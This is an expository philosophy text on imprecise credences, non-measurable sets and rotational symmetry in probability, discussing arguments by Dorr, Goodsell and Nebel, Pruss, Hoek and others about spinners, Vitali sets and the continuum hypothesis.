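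Another reply is to accept the calculation but deny that it has any implications for confidence. Some philosophers think that imprecise credence reflects the vagueness of words like "confident", so you are determinately more confident of one claim than another only if every member of your committee gives the first a higher probability. You might then become more confident, though not determinately so, while your lower credence falls. Dorr responds that the thirty spins should make you determinately more confident. If lower credences don't constrain even determinate changes in confidence, it is hard to see why they would matter to anyone who wants to know how evidence should affect confidence.

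Defining lower credence through betting doesn't help either. On Walley's account, your lower credence in a claim corresponds to the most you would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Dorr thinks that after the thirty spins you could reasonably pay well over 50 cents for a ticket on the ordinary spinner. A lower credence of 5 × 10⁻⁹ would limit you to paying about half a millionth of a cent.

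One could also change the updating rule. Several authors have proposed that, after learning something, people should dismiss the committee members who thought it especially improbable before updating the rest. But all the members give the same probability to your having the ordinary spinner and seeing this exact sequence. They differ only in how probable they think the sequence is on the strange spinner, so the members who remain are those who most expected it from the strange spinner. The lower credence is still about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the upper credence, which would otherwise be 1, may now fall far below 1/2. Dorr concludes that the new rule makes the problem worse. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) study one such rule, Alpha Cut, in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, and also find that it has problems and that there are more promising alternatives.

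Dorr supports the ordinary updating rule by arguing that if two hypotheses both entail what you have learned, learning it should not change how you compare them. "I have the ordinary spinner and saw this sequence" and "I have the strange spinner and saw this sequence" both entail that you saw the sequence. Your credence in the first, given that one of them is true, should therefore be the same after the spins as before. Someone who wants a different updating rule has to reject this principle, not just add a rule about whom to dismiss.

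### Accepting the result

Isaacs and colleagues could agree that the thirty spins should not make you more confident. That might be tolerable if it happened only when God hands out spinners, but Dorr argues that it would be a disaster for science.

The initial odds make little difference. If God's coin had been so biased that you began with credence 0.9999999 in the ordinary spinner, the same thirty results would reduce your lower credence to about 0.05, and it would continue to approach 0 as you kept spinning.

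Physicists think a free neutron has about a 50% chance of decaying within 611 seconds. On a rival hypothesis, its lower chance of decaying in any finite period is 0 and its upper chance is 1. Dorr notes that this hypothesis is rather simple and elegant, so if imprecise chances make sense at all, it would be dogmatic to give it no credence before observing any neutrons. But once it has any positive upper credence, matching makes that upper credence approach 1 as observations accumulate. The lower credence in every competing hypothesis then approaches 0, so no amount of data could make anyone more confident of the standard chance.

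James Joyce, a leading defender of imprecise credences, is willing to accept a result of this kind. In his example, someone gives you one of two coins at random. The first is fair, and you know nothing about the bias of the second. If your committee contains members for every possible bias, then whatever the record of tosses, some member will think that the second coin explains it at least as well as the first. No record can then raise your lower credence that you have the fair coin. Joyce suggests that this need not affect what you do, because you could act as if your committee were smaller.

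Dorr doubts that Isaacs and colleagues could borrow this suggestion. Joyce only needs to make it permissible to act as if you had learned something. But after the thirty spins, it seems you *should* favour the ordinary spinner. A theory of action would have to require you to ignore the members who expected exactly this sequence from the strange spinner, and forbid you to ignore the others instead. Dorr sees no basis for such a rule. Scientists also want to know how neutrons decay, and the rule would only give them a way to act.

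Philosophers call the general phenomenon belief inertia. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that it is much more widespread than Joyce recognises. Joyce wants a committee to include every probability function compatible with the evidence. At the start of an inquiry the evidence rules out very little, so the committee includes functions that no later evidence would change much. Vallinder concludes that nearly all of a person's beliefs would be inert, and that to avoid this she would have to start with a smaller committee, chosen partly on subjective grounds. However, Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise credences avoids the problem.

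These solutions are hard to apply to the strange spinner. Joyce's second coin has a precise chance of landing heads, and the committee is wide only because you don't know that chance. You could start with fewer stubborn members without contradicting anything you know. But God has told you enough to work out that the strange spinner's lamp has the chance [0, 1], so if you match your credence to that chance, you can't start with a smaller range. Matching causes the inertia here, and you would have to give up matching to choose a better committee.

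### Staying within the interval

Dorr would replace matching with a weaker principle: your credence should lie within the interval of the chance, but it can be a narrower interval or a single number. If an event has the chance [0.49, 0.51], this keeps your credence close to 0.5. If the chance is precise, it agrees with Lewis's principle. For the strange spinner's lamp, whose chance is [0, 1], it allows any credence, including a precise 1/2.

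This principle keeps the appeal of matching, but it provides no argument for imprecise credences, because a precise credence within the interval always satisfies it. It also avoids the neutron problem. Dorr sees no obstacle to saying that, given scientists' existing evidence, we should have negligible credence that nature contains significantly imprecise chances.

One worry is that any particular credence within [0, 1] would be arbitrary. Dorr answers by working backwards from judgements about evidence. If your lower credence in the ordinary spinner should be above 1/2 after the thirty spins, then your upper credence in that exact sequence, given the strange spinner, should have been below 2^20/3^30, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Judgements about other sequences would give further limits. These limits would not determine a single credence function, but Dorr thinks that inductive reasoning in general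 does not determine one either. For example, most people agree that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, but nobody can say exactly how much more.

The problem also arises for intervals narrower than [0, 1]. Suppose the strange spinner's blessed points are the set E, with inner measure 0.25 and outer measure 0.75. "Lit" and "unlit" then each have the chance [0.25, 0.75] on each spin, while on the ordinary spinner their chances are 1/3 and 2/3. For either outcome, the ordinary spinner's chance is above the strange spinner's lower chance and below its upper chance. After the thirty spins, your lower credence in the ordinary spinner is about 0.00003. With more spins, it approaches 0 and your upper credence approaches 1. The same happens whenever the ordinary spinner's chance of lighting the lamp lies strictly between the strange spinner's lower and upper chances.

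Someone who stops matching her credences to chances might still want imprecise credences, because they let her treat all rotated copies of a Vitali set alike. Countable additivity requires her upper credence in each copy to be positive, but it could be as low as 0.1. Dorr replies that the same problem then arises with an ordinary spinner that has a smaller blessed arc, such as one twentieth of the rim. If her upper credences multiply across spins as upper chances do, then in the calculation of her lower credence, each light halves the odds that she has the ordinary spinner, and each unlit spin reduces them by about 5%.

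### Do the thirty spins favour the ordinary spinner?

Li questions Dorr's initial judgement. To say that the results favour the ordinary spinner, we must compare how probable they are on each spinner, but on the standard theory they have no probability on the strange one. Li suspects that Dorr's judgement comes from the law of large numbers, which says that in a long run of independent trials with the same probability of success, the proportion of successes approaches that probability. The theorem assumes that the event is measurable, so it implies nothing about how often the strange spinner's lamp will light. Li concludes that people who find Dorr's judgement obvious are assuming measurability without noticing.

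Li admits that the strange spinner's results are sometimes easier to assess. For example, if its blessed points had a very small outer measure, ten lights in thirty would be strong evidence against it. But when the blessed points have inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, no number of lights is high or low enough to be evidence against it.

But Dorr's judgement does not depend on applying the law of large numbers to the strange spinner. Suppose you have no idea how often its lamp will light, and regard every total from 0 to 30 as equally probable. A total of ten then has a probability of 1/31, or about 0.03, on the strange spinner and about 0.15 on the ordinary one. Learning that the total was ten would raise your credence in the ordinary spinner from 0.5 to about 0.83, close to the 0.85 that came from treating each spin as a fair coin toss. The ordinary spinner was likely to give a total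 near ten, so getting ten supports it as long as you did not expect the same result from the strange one.

Li could reply that nothing entitles you to spread your credence evenly over the totals. This seems right if every credence must be justified by known chances, but the neutron example suggests that this requirement is too strong. Scientists know of no chances from which to work out how probable their data would be if neutrons had imprecise chances of decaying, yet the data surely support the standard theory.

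Li would deal with the neutrons by leaving non-measurable hypotheses out of the inquiry. You can't do that with the two spinners, because God has told you that there is a 1/2 chance that yours is the strange one. If you have no credence in the sequence given the strange spinner, you have none in the sequence overall, so you can't work out how confident to be afterwards that you have the ordinary one. You would go from a credence of 1/2 to having no credence, which, as in White's coin case, is no better than dilation. Dorr's case therefore gives Isaacs and colleagues no reason to prefer credence gaps, but it does give them a reason to consider precise credences, even if these have to differ between a set and its rotated copy.

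## Must a region and its rotated copy be equally probable?

Every region of a sphere can have a precise credence only if some region differs in probability from its rotated copy. Isaacs and colleagues assume that this never happens on a fair device. This premise, rotational symmetry, rules out precise probabilities for Robinson's pieces.

The intuition that a region and its rotated copy are equally probable is about fairness. In Goodsell and Nebel's example, the particle emitter and the sphere around it are both perfectly symmetrical, so nothing seems to favour a region over its rotated copy, whether or not the region is measurable. But Robinson's piece B has a rotated copy, B∪C∪D, that contains all of B and two other pieces as well. It is also natural to think that C and D add something to the probability, which would make B∪C∪D more probable than B, so the two intuitions can't both be right.

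### Comparisons without numbers

Thong shows that the conflict remains even if we replace precise numbers with intervals. The interval proposal implies an ordering of events, on which two events with the same interval are equally probable. Some events are not comparable, such as one with the interval [0.1, 0.3] and another with [0, 0.5]. In three dimensions, this ordering must violate either transitivity or additivity. Transitivity means that if X is at most as probable as Y, and Y is at most as probable as Z, then X is at most as probable as Z. Additivity means that adding the same set to two events, when it overlaps neither, doesn't change how they compare.

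The proof is Thong's earlier argument about the ball and the cube, but it uses comparisons of probability instead of numerical probabilities. If both principles held, the ball would be exactly as probable as two copies of itself, and the whole cube would be as probable as the empty set.

Both principles appear in all the major axiom systems for comparative probability. Thong also cites Thomas Icard's versions of the Dutch-book argument for them, in which a person who violates either principle accepts bets that are certain to lose money overall. Someone who insists on both principles and on symmetry must leave some sets out of the ordering. Anyone who wants to have a credence in one of those sets is then "doomed to failure", which was Isaacs and colleagues' complaint about gaps.

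Robinson's pieces show that additivity is the principle that fails. B and B∪C∪D both have the interval [0, 1], so they are equally probable. If we add A to each, the first becomes A∪B, which still has the interval [0, 1], but the second becomes the whole sphere, which has probability 1.

A credal committee satisfies both principles. Thong counts X as at most as probable as Y if every member gives X a probability no higher than Y's. This ordering is transitive, and it is additive because adding Z to both sides raises both of each member's probabilities by the same amount. But the committee can't also make every region exactly as probable as its rotated copies. Every member would then have to give B the same probability as B∪C∪D, and C the same as A∪B∪C, which no precise probability function can do.

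Goodsell and Nebel prove a stronger result in a few lines. They count two regions as equally probable if exactly the same regions are more probable than each of them, and exactly the same regions are less probable. Write X ~ Y for this relation, Ω for the whole sphere and ∅ for the empty set. By symmetry B ~ B∪C∪D, and by additivity we can add A to both sides and then remove A∪B from both:

A∪B ~ Ω

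∅ ~ C∪D

Also by symmetry, C ~ A∪B∪C, and adding D to both sides gives

C∪D ~ Ω

The empty set and the whole sphere are each as probable as C∪D, so they are as probable as each other. Symmetry and additivity are therefore inconsistent with the obvious claim that the particle is more likely to land somewhere than nowhere. Thong's theorem left open the possibility of keeping additivity by giving up the transitivity of "more probable than", but this proof does not use that transitivity.

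Some people doubt additivity for other reasons. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn like the earlier one contains red, blue and yellow marbles, and only the number of red marbles is known. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they always prefer the bet they think they are more likely to win, then adding yellow to both options reverses which one they consider more likely. Goodsell and Nebel think it more plausible that these people have no view about whether red is more likely than blue, and prefer to bet on known probabilities.

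### If additivity goes, do we still need intervals?

Giving up additivity creates a new problem for Isaacs and colleagues. They argued for intervals on the grounds that no precise assignment would work, but many precise assignments work once additivity is dropped. For example, a region's probability could be its outer measure, or the midpoint between its inner and outer measures, which would be 0.5 for the set E. Either choice gives every region a value, gives rotated copies the same value, and agrees with Lebesgue measure on measurable regions. Goodsell and Nebel conclude that the argument for imprecision is incomplete.

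Isaacs and colleagues could reply that these precise values are bad guides to betting. The midpoint for each of Robinson's pieces is 0.5, so someone who bet by the midpoints would pay 50 cents for each of four tickets, one for each of A, B, C and D, that pay $1 if the particle lands in that piece. She would spend $2 to win exactly $1. The interval [0, 1] doesn't commit her to buying any of the tickets. This seems a good reason to prefer intervals to midpoints, but it relies on a form of additivity, so Isaacs and colleagues would still have to explain why comparisons between regions don't have to be additive.

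### Tickets and wagers

Goodsell and Nebel also argue against symmetry by considering when one option is better than another. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if the particle lands in B, and another pays $100 if it lands in B∪C∪D. If rotating a region never changes its probability, neither ticket should be better. But the second pays whenever the first does, and also if the particle lands in C∪D, so it must be better unless C∪D and the empty set are equally probable. The same reasoning about C and A∪B∪C implies that A∪B and the empty set are equally probable. But the particle is certain to land in either A∪B or C∪D.

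This argument doesn't require additivity, only the principle that a region and its complement can't both be equally probable with the empty set, which also holds on the interval proposal. Goodsell and Nebel think Isaacs and colleagues' best reply would be that C∪D, whose interval is [0, 1], is neither equally probable with the empty set nor more probable than it. In that case, the second ticket's extra chance of winning might not make that ticket better.

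Pruss (2022), in *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, describes a case where this reply doesn't help, because one wager pays more than the other wherever a spinner's pointer stops. The case uses a step that is an irrational fraction of a turn, so repeated steps never return to the starting point. Every point on the rim then belongs to an endless chain of points, each one step beyond the last. The axiom of choice allows one point in each chain to be numbered 0, with the points ahead of it numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and those behind it −1, −2, −3 and so on. The wager pays more for higher numbers. It might pay $25 for −1, $50 for 0 and $75 for 1, with every payoff between $0 and $100.

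Rotating the payoffs by one step gives a new wager, in which each point pays what the next point in its chain used to pay. The new wager always pays more, so it is surely better. But it differs from the old one only in where we put the zero mark on the dial. For any amount of money, the points where the new wager pays at least that much are a rotated copy of the points where the old one does. If symmetry holds, the two wagers are equally likely to pay at least any given amount, such as $75, and it is hard to see how one could be better.

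In *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, Pruss admits that an earlier example was less convincing. It was a wager that pays a dollar at the points that are 1, 2, 3 and so on steps from the zero mark. Rotating the wager back by one step adds a winning point and removes none. But there are only countably many winning points, so one can say that the original and rotated wagers both have probability 0 of paying anything.

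In a blog post, Pruss (2022) mentions that causal finitists, who hold that nothing can depend on infinitely many causes, can avoid the problem by denying that anyone could set up the wager with ever-rising payoffs. Isaacs and colleagues could not easily use this reply, since similar reasoning might rule out a lamp wired to a non-measurable set.

Pruss does not conclude that symmetry is false. According to Goodsell and Nebel, this seems to be partly because he sympathizes with an argument by Timothy Williamson, which uses a similar symmetry between sequences of coin tosses to show that an infinite run of heads is no more likely than a contradiction. Williamson's argument concerns only events of measure 0, so it needs symmetry only for measurable sets. Goodsell and Nebel reply that there is less pressure to accept symmetry once we restrict it this way.

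### A weaker symmetry

Goodsell and Nebel think there is a better argument for imprecise probability. Instead of rotational symmetry, it uses comparative invariance, the principle that rotating two regions together never changes which of them is more probable. Comparative invariance is compatible with additivity. For example, both hold if one region is more probable than another only when it contains the other and more besides, since rotations don't change which regions contain which.

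Comparative invariance conflicts with complete comparability, the principle that for any two regions, either one is more probable than the other or they are equally probable. The proof also assumes additivity and transitivity, that no region is less probable than the empty set, and that the whole sphere and the empty set are not equally probable.

Suppose B is at least as probable as C. (If it is the other way round, the argument is similar.) The rotation that turns C into A∪B∪C takes B to a region that doesn't overlap A∪B∪C, and so lies inside D. By comparative invariance, this region is at least as probable as A∪B∪C, so D is too. In particular, D is at least as probable as B. The rotation that turns B into B∪C∪D takes D to a region inside A, so by the same reasoning A is at least as probable as B∪C∪D. Writing ≥ for "at least as probable as", we now have

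A ≥ B∪C∪D ≥ D ≥ A∪B∪C ≥ A

The chain ends where it began, so all these regions are equally probable. Since D is exactly as probable as B∪C∪D, additivity implies that B∪C is exactly as probable as the empty set, and so are B and C separately. Rotating the empty set doesn't change it, so B∪C∪D and A∪B∪C, which are rotated copies of B and C, are also exactly as probable as the empty set. The whole sphere would then be exactly as probable as the empty set, which is absurd.

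So if comparative invariance holds, some regions are not comparable in probability. This is a kind of imprecision, since precise numbers can always be compared. A credal committee can satisfy the principle by including every rotated version of each member. Anything the members agree on then remains true when we rotate all the regions involved.

But Goodsell and Nebel point out that comparative invariance doesn't express the intuition of fairness, which was that a region and its rotated copy have the same probability. On the committee just described, B∪C∪D is more probable than B.

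Goodsell and Nebel also argue that the principle conflicts with ordinary judgements about what is likely. If the sphere is divided into 1,000 equal segments and 999 of them are painted red, the particle is likely to land on red, and rotating the red region doesn't change how probable it is. They add two principles: a region and its complement can't both be likely, and any likely region is more probable than any region that isn't.

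They first show that B is not likely. If it were, it would be more probable than its complement. The rotation that turns C into A∪B∪C would then take B to a region more probable than B. But this region lies inside D, and so inside B's complement, which would therefore be more probable than B, contradicting the assumption.

Red is likely and B is not, so red is more probable than B. By comparative invariance, red is also more probable than B∪C∪D, which is a rotated copy of B. It is therefore more probable than C, which is part of B∪C∪D, and, by invariance again, than A∪B∪C, which is a rotated copy of C. So D, the region outside A∪B∪C, is more probable than the one unpainted segment, the region outside red. The same is true of B∪C∪D, which contains D, and of its rotated copy B. But B has infinitely many rotated copies that don't overlap. A thousand of them, each more probable than a segment,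 would together be more probable than the whole sphere, which consists of a thousand segments.

A believer in imprecise probability can reject the principle that a likely region is always more probable than one that isn't likely. On the committee view, all members give red a probability of 0.999, but some give B a probability near 0 and others give it 1. Red is likely and B isn't, because the members disagree about B. But red isn't more probable than B, because some members give B the higher probability. Goodsell and Nebel find it hard to deny the principle on every reading of "likely". But someone who already thinks B and C aren't comparable has little reason to expect red and B to be comparable.

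### Precise credences without symmetry

Goodsell and Nebel would keep additivity and complete comparability, and restrict symmetry. Dorr defends a similar view about credences, and argues that symmetry is most convincing when two propositions are equally simple. "There will be more heads than tails" and "there will be more tails than heads" are equally simple, which is already a reason to give them equal credence. But "the pointer will stop at a blessed point" is much simpler than "the pointer will stop exactly 17 9/44 degrees clockwise from a blessed point", so Dorr thinks it is a bold step to give them equal credence.

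This suggestion fits the Vitali set well. Countably many rotated copies of V cover the rim, and their probabilities can add up to 1 if they get smaller as the fractions of a turn get more complicated. This would be one way to give simpler hypotheses more credence. But the suggestion is only about credence, and the chance of an event presumably doesn't depend on how simply we can describe it.

Giving up symmetry is not always enough to allow precise probabilities for every set. Ulam proved in 1930 that if a set has the smallest uncountable size, no countably additive probability function that gives each point probability 0 can have a value for every subset. The proof doesn't use rotations. With the axiom of choice, we can put the points of such a set in an order in which each has only countably many points before it. For each point a, we label the points before it with different whole numbers.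 Let S(b, n) be the set of all points a for which b has the label n.

For any point b, the sets S(b, 1), S(b, 2), S(b, 3) and so on together contain every point after b, which is all but countably many points. Their total probability is therefore 1, so at least one of them has positive probability. Since there are uncountably many points b but only countably many labels, uncountably many of the sets S(b, n) have positive probability for some label n. These sets don't overlap, because no point a gives the same label to two others. But at most two non-overlapping sets can have a probability above 1/3, at most three can have a probability above 1/4, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability.

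If the continuum hypothesis is true, the rim of the spinner has this smallest uncountable size. Someone who wants a precise probability for every set of points must therefore reject either countable additivity or the continuum hypothesis. Dorr rejects countable additivity, for reasons unrelated to non-measurable sets.

### Does induction require precise chances?

In *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, Hoek (2020) keeps countable additivity and concludes that the continuum hypothesis is false. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the hypothesis, so Hoek looks for evidence in how scientists reason about chance.

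Suppose a lamp has a button and a hidden random mechanism. You press the button 100 times and the lamp blinks 81 times. You would normally conclude that its chance of blinking is about 80% and expect it to go on blinking about that often. This is reasonable because a chance of 70% fits the record less well, and a chance of 10% fits it very badly. But if the blink might have no defined chance, you can't say how well that hypothesis fits, so the record gives you no reason to dismiss it. Hoek argues that even a slight possibility that an event has no defined chance would undermine ordinary statistical inference. Since such inference works extremely well, we have good reason to think that every event has a chance.

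Hoek argues that intervals don't solve the problem. The lamp's chance of blinking could be [0.79, 0.81], [0.5, 0.9] or [0, 1], and Isaacs and colleagues don't explain how to tell which, or what to expect in each case. If they did develop a method for this, it would often make different predictions from the methods that have worked so well.

One might reply that science needs chances only for observable events, and non-measurable events are unobservable. Hoek compares this reply to accepting that all observable emeralds are green but having no opinion about emeralds too small or far away to see. Hoek admits that non-measurable sets are strange in other ways, which weakens the inference, but thinks it would still be surprising if they lacked chances.

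Hoek also defends countable additivity for chances. Suppose a shaman claims to have a ritual that picks whole numbers at random, with a chance of 1/4 for the number 1, 1/8 for 2, 1/16 for 3, and so on. These chances add up to only 1/2, although some number is certain to come up. A rival hypothesis doubles each chance, so that they add up to 1. Every number is twice as likely on the rival hypothesis, so after ten picks the evidence favours the rival by 1,024 to 1. Nothing could ever count in favour of the shaman's claim, and Hoek doubts that we understand what it would mean for the claim to be true.

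With these premises, Ulam's theorem implies that there are more points on the rim than the continuum hypothesis allows. Vitali's theorem implies that a perfectly fair spinner is impossible. Hoek thinks we can accept this, because real spinners always have some small bias and because other intuitions about rotation are certainly wrong. For example, a set can become a proper part of itself when rotated, which seems impossible. If we take the points 1, 2, 3 and so on radians from the zero mark and rotate them forward by one radian, we get the same set without its first point.

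Li replies that hypotheses without chances don't threaten statistical inference. They don't fit the data as well as the hypothesis of an 80% chance, because they give the data no probability and so can't be compared with it. Even if they did fit equally well, scientists constantly choose between theories that fit the same data by using other criteria, such as theoretical virtues. Li thinks anyone who wants scientists to consider non-measurable hypotheses has to give a specific reason, and no current scientific theory provides one.

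Li also denies that precise chances for all events would refute the continuum hypothesis, because Ulam's proof needs the axiom of choice. In Solovay's model, where every set of points on the rim has a Lebesgue measure, every uncountable subset of the rim has as many points as the whole rim. We can't find out whether the axiom is true by observing spinners and lamps, so Li concludes that Hoek's argument is less empirical than it seems. Hoek answers that we have strong independent reasons to accept the axiom of choice, but none of comparable strength to accept the continuum hypothesis. That is fair, but it means the case against the hypothesis rests partly on mathematics and not only on the success of science.

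A weaker assumption may also be enough to explain that success. Scientists can learn from their data if they have very high credence that the events they study have precise chances. Dorr recommends this attitude toward neutron decay, and it doesn't imply that every set of points on a rim has a chance.

### How severe are the violations?

Isaacs and colleagues object that precise probabilities for all sets of points would violate symmetry to an arbitrarily severe degree. Robinson's pieces show this on the sphere, even with only finite additivity. Piece B has infinitely many non-overlapping rotated copies, so among any 1,001 of them, at least one has a probability below 0.001. The same is true of piece A. The region outside that improbable copy of A has a probability above 0.999. It is also a rotated copy of B, because the region outside A itself is B∪C∪D, which is a rotated copy of B. Any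 precise probability function defined on every region must therefore give one copy of B a probability above 0.999 and another a probability below 0.001.

Goodsell and Nebel agree that this is extremely strange, but they think any view about the probabilities of such regions has strange consequences. For credences, Dorr can say that one copy of B may be much simpler to describe than another. Hoek's position is harder to defend, because a small physical bias does not explain such a large difference. Even if an emitter were so nearly fair that rotating any measurable region changed the chance of hitting it by less than one in a billion, the emitter would still have to be almost certain to hit one copy of B and almost certain to miss another.
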